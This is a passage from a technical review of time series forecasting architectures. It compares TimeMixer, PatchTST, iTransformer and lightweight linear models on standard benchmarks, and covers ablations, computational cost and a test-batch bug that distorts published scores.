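A 96-step window puts plain linear models at a disadvantage because it is too short to cover some of the cycles in the data. CycleNet's linear version, which stores the cycle, is a better simple competitor. According to the released logs that Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged, it beat TimeMixer with the same 96 steps on Electricity (0.170 against 0.182) and ETTh1 (0.433 against 0.447), and the two were level on Traffic. TimeMixer was better on Weather (0.240 against 0.255) and slightly better on ETTm1 (0.381 against 0.386). The comparison suggests that much of TimeMixer's lead over DLinear on periodic data comes from DLinear's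 window being too short to cover the cycle.

### Short-term forecasts

Wang and colleagues also tested two short-horizon tasks. On the four PEMS road traffic datasets, the models predicted the next hour (12 steps of five minutes) from the previous eight hours. The scores are mean absolute errors in the original units.

| Dataset | TimeMixer | SCINet | DLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 14.63 | 15.97 | 19.70 | 18.95 |
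| PEMS04 | 19.21 | 20.35 | 24.62 | 24.86 |
| PEMS07 | 20.57 | 22.79 | 28.65 | 27.87 |
| PEMS08 | 15.22 | 17.38 | 20.26 | 20.35 |

TimeMixer's errors are 22 to 28% below DLinear's. The gain on PEMS04 came from the MLPs applied over time. When Wang and colleagues removed the seasonal-trend split and the mixing between resolutions, TimeMixer's error on PEMS04 rose to 24.87, the same as PatchTST's. They attribute the weak scores of DLinear and PatchTST to channel independence, since road sensors influence one another, but the stripped model still had whatever channel mixing the embedding provides and did no better than PatchTST.

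On the 100,000 series of M4, TimeMixer had an average percentage error of 11.72, ahead of TimesNet (11.83), N-BEATS (11.85) and DLinear (13.64). Its lead over TimesNet is smaller than the standard deviation of TimesNet's score (0.12), and N-BEATS ran without the averaging over many models used in its original version. The results show that small nonlinear networks beat a linear map on short, varied series, but the results don't establish that TimeMixer is more accurate than the other networks.

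### When every model can choose its settings

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the long-horizon tests after tuning the look-back (96, 192, 336 or 512 steps), learning rate, number of layers, width and training time. They describe the results as an upper bound on each model's performance. The table compares the two set-ups at H = 336.

| Dataset | TimeMixer, 96 steps | PatchTST, 96 steps | TimeMixer, searched | PatchTST, searched |
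|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.251 | 0.284 | 0.241 | 0.306 |
| Solar-Energy | 0.231 | 0.301 | 0.200 | 0.273 |
| Electricity | 0.185 | 0.217 | 0.161 | 0.163 |
| Traffic | 0.498 | 0.517 | 0.385 | 0.392 |
| ETTh1 | 0.484 | 0.546 | 0.430 | 0.422 |
| ETTm1 | 0.390 | 0.421 | 0.360 | 0.369 |
| ETTm2 | 0.298 | 0.309 | 0.279 | 0.274 |

TimeMixer's lead on Electricity shrinks from 15% to 1%, and PatchTST moves ahead on ETTh1 and ETTm2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap narrows but argue that TimeMixer is still worth using because it runs faster.

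The 0.306 reported for PatchTST on Weather is probably a mistake. A search should not raise the error from 0.284 to 0.306, and Li and colleagues measured 0.249 for PatchTST with a 336-step window, which was one of the options in the search. Using 0.249 instead would lower PatchTST's Weather average from 0.241 to about 0.227, close to TimeMixer's 0.222. Solar-Energy would then be the only dataset in the table on which TimeMixer has a large and believable lead over PatchTST. The search also left TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer untouched, and their Weather averages are the same in both comparisons.

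TSMixer also came close to TimeMixer after the search, averaging 0.350 on ETTm1 against TimeMixer's 0.348, and 0.418 on ETTh1 against 0.411. It was further behind on Electricity (0.167 against 0.156) and Traffic (0.415 against 0.387). Look-back length can change how these models rank. Abdelmalak and colleagues found that a channel-mixing TimeMixer did worse than Crossformer, a Transformer, with a look-back of 96 steps but better with 336.

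### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues removed or altered the parts of TimeMixer one at a time. The first three columns give MSEs at H = 336, and the last gives the mean absolute error on PEMS04 with 12 steps.

| Version | ETTm1, L = 96 | ETTm1, L = 336 | Traffic, L = 96 | PEMS04, L = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.390 | 0.360 | 0.498 | 19.21 |
| One predictor, on the finest series | 0.402 | 0.375 | 0.518 | 21.67 |
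| No seasonal mixing | 0.411 | 0.390 | 0.532 | 24.49 |
| No trend mixing | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.525 | 22.91 |
| Both mixing directions reversed | 0.412 | 0.384 | 0.564 | 22.27 |
| No split and no mixing | 0.405 | 0.401 | 0.558 | 24.87 |

The full model was best in every column. On ETTm1 with 96 steps, though, the best and worst results differ by only 6%. Removing the split and all the mixing raised the error less there than removing the seasonal mixing alone, which is hard to explain if each part helps independently. Differences this small may be partly due to chance. The parts matter more on Traffic and PEMS04, where removing them raised the error by 12% and 29%.

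An ablation compares a model with a damaged version of itself, which may be a poor forecaster. On ETTm1 with L = H = 336, the stripped TimeMixer scored 0.401 and the full model 0.360. In Li and colleagues' runs with the same window and horizon, RLinear scored 0.370 and PatchTST 0.366. The full TimeMixer is 10% better than the stripped version but only 3% better than RLinear. Mixing helps this architecture considerably but gives it only a small advantage over the simplest alternative.

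The number of resolutions has a modest effect. On ETTm1 at H = 720, the error was 0.469 after averaging once, 0.454 after three times and 0.461 after five. Replacing the moving average with a Fourier method, which takes the strongest frequencies as the seasonal part, lowered the error at H = 336 from 0.390 to 0.383. Wang and colleagues kept the moving average because it is simpler.

### Few parameters and little computation are different things

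Whether TimeMixer counts as lightweight depends on the measure and the dataset. In the TimeBase paper's efficiency comparison on Electricity at L = H = 720, Huang and colleagues counted 5.58 million parameters for TimeMixer and 5.47 million for iTransformer. However, one forecast took 30.3 billion MACs with TimeMixer and 1.79 billion with iTransformer.

The architecture explains both numbers. Nearly all of TimeMixer's weights are in the layers over time. If the hidden layer of each mixing MLP is as long as its output, then a model with three averaging steps and B blocks has about

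$$2.95\,B\,L^2 + 1.875\,LH$$

weights in those layers. The first term is the mixing, and the second is the four predictors. With L = H = 96 and two blocks, this is about 72,000, roughly eight times a linear map. With L = H = 720 and three blocks, it is 5.56 million, and the constants bring the total to 5.58 million, which matches the published count. (Wang and colleagues list two blocks for Electricity, so the comparison evidently used a deeper version.)

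TimeMixer applies each of these weights to every feature of every channel. Electricity has 321 channels and the model uses 16 features per time step, so each weight is used in 5,136 multiplications per forecast. That gives 28.6 billion MACs, most of the 30.3 billion total. iTransformer turns each channel's entire window into one token, so it uses most of its weights about once per channel, and 5.47 million weights × 321 channels gives 1.76 billion MACs. A single linear map at this size takes 0.17 billion MACs.

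Wang and colleagues nevertheless report low memory use and fast training steps. They measured both on ETTh1 with 16 windows at a time:

| Model | Memory, 192 steps | Time, 192 steps | Memory, 3,072 steps | Time, 3,072 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 1,003 MiB | 7 ms | 1,411 MiB | 16 ms |
| DLinear | 1,001 MiB | 2 ms | 1,239 MiB | 15 ms |
| PatchTST | 1,919 MiB | 18 ms | 16,119 MiB | 94 ms |

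These measurements are consistent with the MAC count. ETTh1 has seven channels, while Electricity has 46 times as many. A graphics processor also computes large matrix products in parallel, so until its capacity is full, a model can do much more arithmetic than DLinear in almost the same time. The memory figures at 192 steps mostly reflect what the software itself uses, since DLinear has hardly any weights but needs about as much memory as TimeMixer. On a small device or with hundreds of channels, the extra arithmetic would make a noticeable difference.

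TimeMixer's size also grows with the square of the window's length. With two blocks and a 3,072-step window, the mixing layers alone have about 56 million weights. Wang and colleagues call this a limitation, particularly for mobile applications.

The mismatch between parameter count and computation can be even larger. SSCNN, a 2024 model that separates a series into long-term, seasonal, short-term and spatial components, has only about 5,000 parameters on the ETT data. According to Ait Yahia and colleagues, it still needs more arithmetic than iTransformer because it keeps a representation of every time step and reuses its few weights on all of them. On a CPU, PatchTST takes 249 milliseconds per forecast with 8.69 million parameters, while Informer takes 73 milliseconds with 22.45 million.

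Training memory depends mostly on the intermediate results a model has to keep until it computes its gradients. When training on 12 windows of the Electricity dataset at a time, PatchTST needs 18 gigabytes and TimeBase needs 89 megabytes.

### TimeMixer++ and LiteMixer

TimeMixer has two successors, one that handles more tasks and one that needs less computation. The first, *TimeMixer++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025), extends the design to a general time series model that also handles tasks such as classification, anomaly detection and filling in missing values. It combines several sampling rates with several frequency resolutions and adapts the mixing to the task. The paper reports the best results on eight kinds of task. Its main argument is this breadth, and it provides little information about how small a forecaster can be.

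LiteMixer (2025), from the same group as the parameter survey, cuts the cost of TimeMixer for mobile and edge devices. Ait Yahia and colleagues set out to minimise the number of parameters while keeping the error at or below TimeMixer's. They replaced the MLP that merges the seasonal and trend streams with a gate:

$$x = g_s\odot x_s + g_t\odot x_t$$

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. A small linear layer followed by a sigmoid, a function with values between 0 and 1, computes the gates g_s and g_t from the two streams. If the seasonal value is 2, the trend value is 5 and the gates are 0.9 and 0.4, the result is 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The gate cuts the parameters in that step by over 80%. LiteMixer also shares one embedding and one set of mixing MLPs across the resolutions.

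The model runs a small convolutional block, based on TimesNet, only for segments whose energy is spread over many frequencies, which are hard to forecast. It skips the block about half the time, which reduces computation but not the number of parameters, since the model must still store the block's weights.

LiteMixer has 15.75% fewer parameters than TimeMixer on average, and up to 32% fewer on the ETT data at H = 96. It had the lowest average error on four of five datasets (Weather, ETTh1, ETTm1 and ETTm2) and the second lowest on ETTh2. This reduction is useful and loses no accuracy, but it is tiny compared with folding, which cuts parameters by a factor of several hundred. Cutting the 5.58 million parameters on Electricity by 16% would leave about 4.7 million, nine times as many as a linear map has.

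### XLinear and external inputs

In many practical problems, one series affects another but not the reverse. For example, local weather changes a lake's temperature, and a forecaster who wants to predict that temperature can usually get weather data easily. *XLinear* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small MLP model for this case, which is nonlinear despite its name.

XLinear normalises each series with RevIN and embeds its window as a list of d numbers. To the target's list it attaches a global token, which is another d numbers that the model learns. Two gates follow, both of the form

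$$z' = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big)\odot z$$

The sigmoid σ gives each element of z a factor between 0 and 1. If z is (2, −1, 0.5) and the factors are (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), the output is (1.8, −0.1, 0.25). The first gate acts on the target's list and its global token together, so the token then contains information about the target's history. The second gate acts across series, on the global token and the embedded external series. External information therefore reaches the target only through the token, a restriction meant to keep noise from the other series out of the target's own features. A final linear layer turns the target's features and the token into the forecast.

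The factors depend on the window, so XLinear can give a feature little weight in one week and use it in the next. Attention can do this too, but XLinear does it with less computation. When every channel is both a target and an input, the model applies the same gates to all of them.

Chen and colleagues tested XLinear on seven of the usual datasets and on five with external inputs: one on crop yields, two on dissolved oxygen in Australian rivers and two on water temperature at a dam. They report better accuracy than the leading models in each group, including RLinear and DLinear, and training at least 30% faster than efficient Transformers. In one test on the Electricity dataset, the models forecast one customer's consumption using that of the other 320 customers as external inputs. XLinear was the most accurate of the ten models and trained about as fast as RLinear and DLinear.

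The comparison with the two linear models has limited value because RLinear and DLinear forecast each series from its own past and cannot use the external inputs. A lead over them therefore combines the benefit of the extra data with the benefit of the gates. None of the listed baselines is a linear regression that also uses the external series. Such a model could well be competitive, since linear models beat Transformers in the UrbanAI challenge, where external variables were the only input. Chen and colleagues also used a single random seed and ran nearly all the tests with a 96-step window, the length at which RLinear and DLinear are weakest. The comparison with TimeXer, a Transformer designed for external inputs, is a fairer test of the architecture because both models can use the same information.

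## PatchTST and iTransformer: where attention earns its cost

The Transformers that lost to linear models in 2022 mostly used one token per time step, which held the readings of every channel. PatchTST (ICLR 2023) and iTransformer (ICLR 2024) kept ordinary attention but changed the tokens. PatchTST uses a stretch of one channel's history as a token, and iTransformer uses one channel's entire window. Their results are the strongest evidence for attention on the standard benchmarks.

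### PatchTST: stretches of history as tokens

Zeng and colleagues objected that a single meter reading means little without its neighbours. Nie and colleagues therefore cut each channel's window into overlapping patches. With four-step patches that start every two steps, the window 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 gives the patches 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8. They then add two copies of the last value to make a fourth patch, 7, 8, 8, 8.

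PatchTST uses 16-step patches that start every eight steps, and each patch is one token. A 336-step window gives 42 patches, and a 512-step window gives the 64 "words" in the paper's title. With 42 tokens, attention compares 1,764 pairs, compared with 112,896 if each of the 336 steps were a token.

PatchTST maps each patch linearly to a vector, adds a learned position embedding, and passes the resulting tokens through a standard Transformer encoder. A final linear layer maps the concatenated encoder outputs to the H future values. The model normalises each window and processes every channel separately with the same weights.

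Using fewer tokens makes long windows practical to compute, and longer windows can improve accuracy. On Traffic at H = 96, a version with single-step tokens had an error of 0.518 with 96 past steps and 0.397 with 336. Sampling every fourth step of a 380-step window gave an error of 0.447, so the longer history helped even with the number of tokens held at 96. Patches lowered the error with 336 steps to 0.367 and cut the running time from 10,040 seconds to 464. PatchTST also kept improving as the window grew to 720 steps. The Transformers that Zeng and colleagues tested had not improved with longer windows, which was one of the team's main arguments.

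The table compares PatchTST with DLinear when both read 336 steps. The scores are averages over the four horizons.

| Dataset | PatchTST | DLinear | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.396 | 0.434 | −9% |
| Weather | 0.230 | 0.246 | −7% |
| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.166 | −3% |
| ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.423 | −1% |
| ETTh2 | 0.331 | 0.431 | −23% |
| ETTm1 | 0.352 | 0.357 | −1% |
| ETTm2 | 0.258 | 0.267 | −4% |

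PatchTST's large gain over DLinear on ETTh2 has little to do with attention. PatchTST normalises each window and DLinear does not, and RLinear, which also normalises, does as well as PatchTST there. Normalisation also explains part of the gain on the influenza series ILI, where PatchTST's error was 29% below DLinear's, since NLinear had already closed much of that gap by subtracting the last value of each window. Traffic and Weather are better tests of attention.

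Nie and colleagues tested the older Transformers more fairly than Zeng and colleagues had, running FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with six window lengths and keeping the best result for each. PatchTST's error was still 20% lower than that of the best older Transformer.

### Separate channels mattered more than patches

PatchTST changed two things at once, so Nie and colleagues tested each alone. These are the errors at H = 96 with a 336-step window:

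| Tokens | Channels | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | separate | 0.152 | 0.130 | 0.367 |
| Single steps | separate | 0.164 | 0.136 | 0.397 |
| Patches | mixed | 0.168 | 0.196 | 0.595 |
| Single steps | mixed | 0.177 | 0.205 | out of memory |
| DLinear | separate | 0.176 | 0.140 | 0.410 |

On Electricity and Traffic, separating the channels cut the error by more than a third, while patches cut it by 4 to 8%. Once the channels were separated, attention beat DLinear on all three datasets even with single-step tokens. So the main handicap of the 2022 Transformers on these datasets was probably the mixing of channels, not the single-step tokens that Zeng and colleagues criticised.

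The amount of training data may explain why. Traffic provides about 12,000 overlapping training windows for a channel-mixing model, but about ten million for a model that treats the 862 sensors as separate examples. The second model also avoids compressing 862 readings into each token.

A nonlinear model can also learn from a task other than forecasting. Nie and colleagues hid 40% of the patches, trained PatchTST to reconstruct them, and then fine-tuned it to forecast. On Traffic at H = 96, this lowered the error from 0.367 to 0.352, but part of the gain came from a longer input, since the pre-trained model read 512 steps and the model trained only to forecast read 336. With 512 steps, the forecast-only model had an error of 0.360, so pre-training itself lowered the error by about 2%. Pre-training on Electricity and fine-tuning on Traffic gave an error of 0.388, worse than training on Traffic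 from the start.

### iTransformer: one token per channel

PatchTST cannot use one sensor's readings to forecast another's. *iTransformer* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) restored that ability in a different way from the older models. A small network compresses each channel's whole look-back window into one token, so Traffic has 862 tokens and ETTh1 has seven. Attention then compares the channels. A feed-forward network shared across channels processes each token, and a final layer maps it to that channel's forecast.

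Suppose sensors A, B and C stand along one road, and one number in each sensor's token represents any rise in traffic over the last few hours. The number is 4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If B's attention weights on A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, B receives 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. The forecast for B can now reflect a jam that has so far reached only A.

This design avoids the complaint that attention ignores order, because channels have no natural order. The weights of the layers that read the window encode the order of the time steps, as in a linear forecaster. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the forecasting over time essentially to linear layers.

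Each model used 96 past steps as input, and the results are averages over four horizons, which range from 12 to 48 steps for the PEMS road sensors and from 96 to 720 for the other datasets. The ETT row averages the four ETT datasets.

| Dataset | iTransformer | PatchTST | RLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS | 0.119 | 0.217 | 0.514 |
| Traffic | 0.428 | 0.481 | 0.626 |
| Solar-Energy | 0.233 | 0.270 | 0.369 |
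| Electricity | 0.178 | 0.205 | 0.219 |
| Weather | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.272 |
| Exchange | 0.360 | 0.367 | 0.378 |
| ETT | 0.383 | 0.381 | 0.380 |

The gains are large on the datasets with more than a hundred channels and absent on the ETT data. Attention between channels is not enough by itself, since Crossformer, which also uses it, scored 0.550 on Traffic, worse than PatchTST. Liu and colleagues suggest that Crossformer adds noise by relating patches from different channels that are not aligned in time.

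The 96-step window makes linear models look weaker than they are, because linear models that store the cycle do much better with it than RLinear. Miao and colleagues' closed-form cycle model beat iTransformer on two of three PEMS sets, and on Electricity the linear version of CycleNet scored 0.170 against iTransformer's 0.178. The exception is Traffic, where CycleNet scored 0.486, level with PatchTST and well behind iTransformer.

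### All models at a look-back of 720

Look-back length confounds most comparisons between small models and Transformers. In the PhaseFormer paper, Niu and colleagues ran both kinds with the same 720 look-back steps, using the official code and recommended settings for the competing models. The table gives the MSE averaged over the four horizons.

| Dataset | PatchTST | iTransformer | PhaseFormer | SparseTSF | TimeBase |
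|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.403 | 0.406 | 0.404 |
| ETTh2 | 0.344 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.345 | 0.347 |
| ETTm1 | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.346 | 0.362 | 0.356 |
| ETTm2 | 0.251 | 0.278 | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.250 |
| Weather | 0.223 | 0.233 | 0.223 | 0.243 | 0.227 |
| Electricity | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.168 | 0.167 |
| Traffic | 0.394 | 0.406 | 0.386 | 0.413 | 0.418 |

On the ETT data, folded linear models with a few hundred to a few thousand parameters match or beat PatchTST. On Electricity, all five models are within 6% of one another. The models differ more clearly on Traffic, where PatchTST and PhaseFormer have errors 5% and 7% lower than SparseTSF's. PatchTST's lead over SparseTSF shrinks as the forecast horizon grows, from 7% at 96 steps to 4% at 720.

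iTransformer's position changes most. With 96 steps it beat PatchTST on Traffic by 11%, and with 720 it trails by 3%. The likely reason is that other sensors partly make up for missing history. A window of four days contains no full week, but 862 sensors together show much about what kind of day it is. Once a model can read four weeks of a sensor's own past, the other sensors add less.

Niu and colleagues report that PhaseFormer beats PatchTST by 6.3% on Traffic. That figure is consistent with the mean absolute errors (0.249 against 0.266), but the lead in mean squared error is 2%.

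The comparison comes from the team that designed one of the models, and it has other weaknesses. PatchTST's 0.169 on Electricity looks too high. Nie and colleagues reported an average of 0.159 with 512 steps, which would put PatchTST level with PhaseFormer and 5% ahead of TimeBase. The full results also contain what look like copying mistakes. The Traffic scores listed for FITS equal iTransformer's at three of the four horizons, and the FITS scores on ETTm2 are identical for 336 and 720 steps, so the table above omits FITS. PatchTST's Traffic score is more reliable because it agrees with the 0.391 that Nie and colleagues measured.

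### Why Traffic is different

Traffic has many correlated channels, daily and weekly cycles, and possibly patterns that no linear map can follow. Ait Yahia and colleagues attribute the gap to the combination of the cycles and the correlated channels, which they say "no linear map absorbs". Folding did not cause the gap, because in their experiments the folded map was at most 2% worse than the full linear map on this dataset.

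Information from other sensors cannot explain the gap either, because PatchTST and PhaseFormer have the lowest errors and forecast each sensor only from its own past. The many sensors may still help indirectly by supplying enough data to train a nonlinear model.

A linear model can handle the two cycles on their own. With 720 steps, CycleNet, which stores a cycle for every sensor, did no better than SparseTSF, which has to infer the cycles from the window. The linear models therefore don't need a better estimate of the average week.

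A linear map cannot use the cycles differently on different days. Suppose a sensor normally reads 10 at 8:00 on weekdays and 4 on Saturdays, and half of any excess usually carries over to the next day. After a Tuesday reading of 12, a linear map can correctly forecast 11 for Wednesday. After a Friday reading of 12, the same weights give 5 for Saturday, although the commuters who caused the excess are at home. A nonlinear model can recognise from the input window where the weekend falls and leave out the carried-over excess.

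This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly, for instance by fitting a separate linear map for each day of the week. Some indirect evidence is consistent with it. PhaseFormer gained much more from exchanging information between times of day through attention than through a linear exchange. Niu and colleagues also found that, in one Traffic window, neighbouring hours used the same routers, and hours with a strong weekly pattern had different attention weights from an hour that stayed stable.

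A second possibility is that sensors differ. A linear map with shared weights applies the same weights to a commuter motorway and a quiet link road, while a nonlinear model can tell them apart from their input windows. The systematic search over ridge regressions, which could fit channels separately, lowered the Traffic error at H = 96 from 0.385 to 0.379, compared with 0.360 for PatchTST. Separate fitting and better preprocessing together closed about a quarter of the gap.

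A small network can use the input window to choose the weights. Niu and colleagues trained PhaseFormer in three sizes on Traffic at H = 96. The version with about 1,700 parameters scored 0.361, the one with 5,500 scored 0.366, and the one with 37,000 scored 0.360. In the same paper, PatchTST scored 0.363 with 7.6 million parameters.

### What forecasting Transformers learn

Benchmark scores do not show whether the attention layers are responsible for a model's accuracy, so several groups have examined the models themselves. Their results add to the evidence from frozen extractors that these networks often do little that simpler layers could not.

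Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, turned existing forecasting Transformers into MLPs step by step and found that the Transformer blocks often already behaved like simple MLPs. They then built a dataset on which they knew how attention should behave, and found that it didn't behave that way. They attribute this to the embedding, the first layer that turns readings into tokens, which they say fails to give attention a well-organised space to work in. If they are right, the problem is one of design, and better tokens might help.

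**Dependence within and between channels.** In *A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, Chen, Céspedes and Barnaghi (2025) compared models whose tokens are single time steps, patches or whole channels. They wanted to know why patch and channel tokens do about equally well, although attention relates patches in one design and channels in the other. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and trained the models on synthetic data with known dependencies.

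"A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting" found that most of the accuracy on the benchmarks comes from each channel's own past, and links between channels contribute little. Normalising each window and using skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, were also crucial. Skip connections can carry a model's input almost unchanged to the final layer, so good scores don't necessarily mean that the attention layers improve the forecast.

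The study attributes this finding largely to the benchmarks, whose series are stationary and depend mainly on their own past values. Its conclusions were also checked on healthcare data. The evidence is therefore stronger for a claim about the usual datasets than for one about Transformers. The finding also agrees with the 720-step comparison, where access to other channels did not help iTransformer, except perhaps on Electricity.

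Researchers often find superposition in language models, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Yıldırım looked for it in the cut-down, one-layer PatchTST using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of mostly zeros, so that each entry ideally stands for one feature.

If features overlapped in the feed-forward layer (superposition), an autoencoder with more entries should separate them better, and forecasts made from its reconstructed activations should improve. Yıldırım trained autoencoders with half as many entries as the layer has dimensions and with four times as many, and the resulting forecast errors differed by only 0.214% on average. Multiplying each of the ten most active entries by five shifted the forecasts by about 0.03 standard deviations on average. Yıldırım concludes that superposition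 is not necessary for competitive scores on these benchmarks.

The result is more convincing because the layer was narrow, and features are more likely to overlap in a narrow layer. But the study covers only one type of layer in one small architecture, trained with one random seed. On Electricity at H = 96, replacing the activations raised the error by about 3% regardless of the autoencoder's size, so the autoencoders failed to capture something useful there.

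The small model matched the original PatchTST of Nie and colleagues on Weather and Electricity, but its error on Traffic was 5 to 8% higher, averaging 0.423 against 0.396. DLinear averages 0.434 on Traffic, so most of PatchTST's advantage over DLinear disappeared with the smaller network, although the training set-up also changed. The claim that the benchmarks do not need rich internal features is therefore weakest on Traffic, the one dataset where attention clearly helps.

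In an autoregressive process, each value is a fixed weighted sum of the last few values plus noise, so the best possible forecaster is linear and a Transformer can at best match it. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) analyses such processes and finds limits on what Transformers can represent compared with classical linear forecasters.

### Transformers on noisy data

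Real series mix many kinds of dependence, so it is hard to tell which ones a model has used. *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting* (Garcia and Remy, 2026) used generated data for which the best possible forecast was known. Each dataset had ten series, 20 input features per series and 2,500 time steps for training, about ten years of daily data. A model's score was the correlation between its forecast and the best possible one, so a perfect score was 1 however noisy the target.

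Their Transformer alternates attention over time with attention over series. They compared it with an MLP, with boosting (a sum of many small decision trees) and with Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. The table shows three of the models when the best forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with the target:

| What the target depends on | Lasso | MLP | Transformer |
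|---|---|---|---|
| Current features, linearly | 0.995 | 0.435 | 0.693 |
| Features one step earlier | 0.996 | 0.438 | 0.734 |
| Features of other series | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.589 |
| One feature times the sign of another | about 0 | about 0 | 0.493 |

When the dependence is linear and stays within a series, Lasso is nearly perfect and the Transformer does much worse. Even when the best forecast has a correlation of only 0.1 with the target, Lasso reaches 0.785 on the current features, compared with 0.212 for the Transformer. At a correlation of 0.02, the noisiest setting, both are close to zero (0.038 for Lasso and 0.045 for the Transformer).

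Attention does better in the last row because the sign of the second feature determines whether the first raises or lowers the target. If the first feature is 0.8, the predictable part of the target is −0.8 when the second is −1.3 and 0.8 when the second is 1.3. The first feature is as likely to push the target up as down, so on average the two have no linear relation and Lasso finds nothing. The MLP could represent the rule, but it receives 2,000 inputs at once and does not learn which two matter.

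The cross-series result is less clear. Lasso could not fully represent the links between the ten series, because the links differed from series to series and it used one set of weights for all of them. Lasso still beat the Transformer at an intermediate noise level (0.2), scoring 0.288 to 0.218. The Transformer also failed when the target depended on other series at an earlier step, as when a traffic jam moves along a road, and the MLP did best on that test. When Garcia and Remy combined all the effects in one target, Lasso had the best overall score because it captured the linear parts well.

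Forcing the attention weights to be sparse during training improved the Transformer's correlation by 10 to 20% in the noisy settings. All the inputs were independent random numbers, with no cycles or trends, so the results show which kinds of dependence suit attention but not how often they occur in practice.

### How large the advantage is

The fairest test of attention compares it with the best linear model for each dataset, including linear models that store a cycle or use separate weights for each channel. In this table, long windows are 336 to 720 steps, and scores are averaged over the four horizons.

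| Dataset | Window | Attention | Linear | Attention's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 96 | iTransformer 0.428 | CycleNet 0.486 | 12% lower |
| Traffic | long | PatchTST 0.394 | CycleNet 0.406 | 3% lower |
| Electricity | 96 | iTransformer 0.178 | CycleNet 0.170 | 5% higher |
| Electricity | long | PatchTST 0.159 | CycleNet 0.157 | 1% higher |
| Weather | long | PatchTST 0.223 | RLinear, per channel 0.223 | equal |
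| ETTm1 | long | PatchTST 0.352 | CycleNet 0.355 | 1% lower |

Traffic is the only dataset here where attention has a clear advantage. The numbers come from different papers, and choosing the linear model by its test score somewhat favors the linear side. Traffic has the most channels, which provide a lot of training data for shared weights, and its cycles probably interact in ways that fixed weights cannot capture. Attention's advantage is largest when the window is too short to contain the weekly cycle, and a forecaster with more history can remove most of that gap by lengthening the window.

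Niu and colleagues count 499 billion arithmetic operations for one PatchTST forecast of all of Traffic, with 720 past steps and H = 96, and 11.7 billion for iTransformer. A full linear map needs about 0.12 billion. In a data centre that forecasts once an hour, the difference would hardly matter, and a 3 to 6% lower error could easily justify the extra computation. PatchTST would be impractical on a sensor's own processor, and PhaseFormer gets the same accuracy on Traffic at H = 96 with far less arithmetic.

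Modeling links between series could help much more on other data. *Towards Efficient Large Scale Spatial-Temporal Time Series Forecasting via Improved Inverted Transformers* (2025) lists results for road sensors in San Diego, with forecasts up to 12 steps ahead. A linear baseline had a mean absolute error of 25.85, and Graph WaveNet, a network that passes information between sensors, had 18.12, or 30% lower. An LSTM, which is nonlinear but has no graph of the sensors, did slightly worse than the linear baseline, at 26.73, so the gain seems to come from the links and not from nonlinearity alone.

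Attention is one way to use links between channels, but Graph WaveNet relies mainly on convolutions over a graph. Chen and colleagues report that their XLinear model, which passes information between channels through MLP gates, has lower errors than iTransformer at a look-back of 96.

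## Re-running and auditing the benchmarks

With long look-back windows, attention models outperform the best linear models by about 3% on the Traffic dataset and by almost nothing elsewhere. Differences this small are meaningful only if the published scores are accurate to a percent or two. Since 2024, several teams have re-run the models or read their code and found that many of the scores are less accurate than that.

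### A bug that drops test windows

A test loader passes test windows to the trained model in groups called batches. The code released with Informer, which many later papers built on, discards the last batch if it is incomplete. Test windows are in date order, so the code always discards the latest ones. The same setting does little harm in training, where the windows are in random order and different ones are discarded each time.

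Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TFB*, show how batch size can change the number of test windows scored. The ETTh2 test period has 2,880 hours, which gives 2,880 − 336 + 1 = 2,545 windows at H = 336. A batch size of 32 makes 79 full batches and leaves 17 windows over, which the code ignores. A batch size of 128 leaves out 113 windows, and one of 512 leaves out 497, almost a fifth of the test set. A batch size of 1 leaves out none. The table shows their ETTh2 scores for three models.

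| Batch size | Windows lost | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.408 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

Dropping 113 windows, or 4% of the test set, lowers PatchTST's error by 11%. Judging from the averages, PatchTST's error on those windows is about 1.4, more than three times its overall error. FEDformer's error on them is only about 0.84, so dropping them helps it less. FEDformer therefore has a lower error than PatchTST on the full test set but a higher one at batch sizes of 64 and above, so using the same batch size for every model does not make the comparison fair.

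The effect is much smaller on large datasets. Electricity has 4,925 test windows at H = 336, and a batch size of 32 drops 29 of them.

Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official code of the main lightweight models in September 2026. FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch still dropped the last test batch by default, as did RLinear, whose code dates from September 2023, before the bug report. xPatch keeps the option to match published scores, and its documentation points to separate results obtained with the option off. The code for DLinear, FITS, SparseTSF, TimeBase, PhaseFormer and CycleNet now scores every window, as does the widely used Time-Series-Library. The bug may partly explain why RLinear scored 0.325 on ETTh2 in its own paper and 0.369 when Baig and Gillani retrained it.

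### Look-back length

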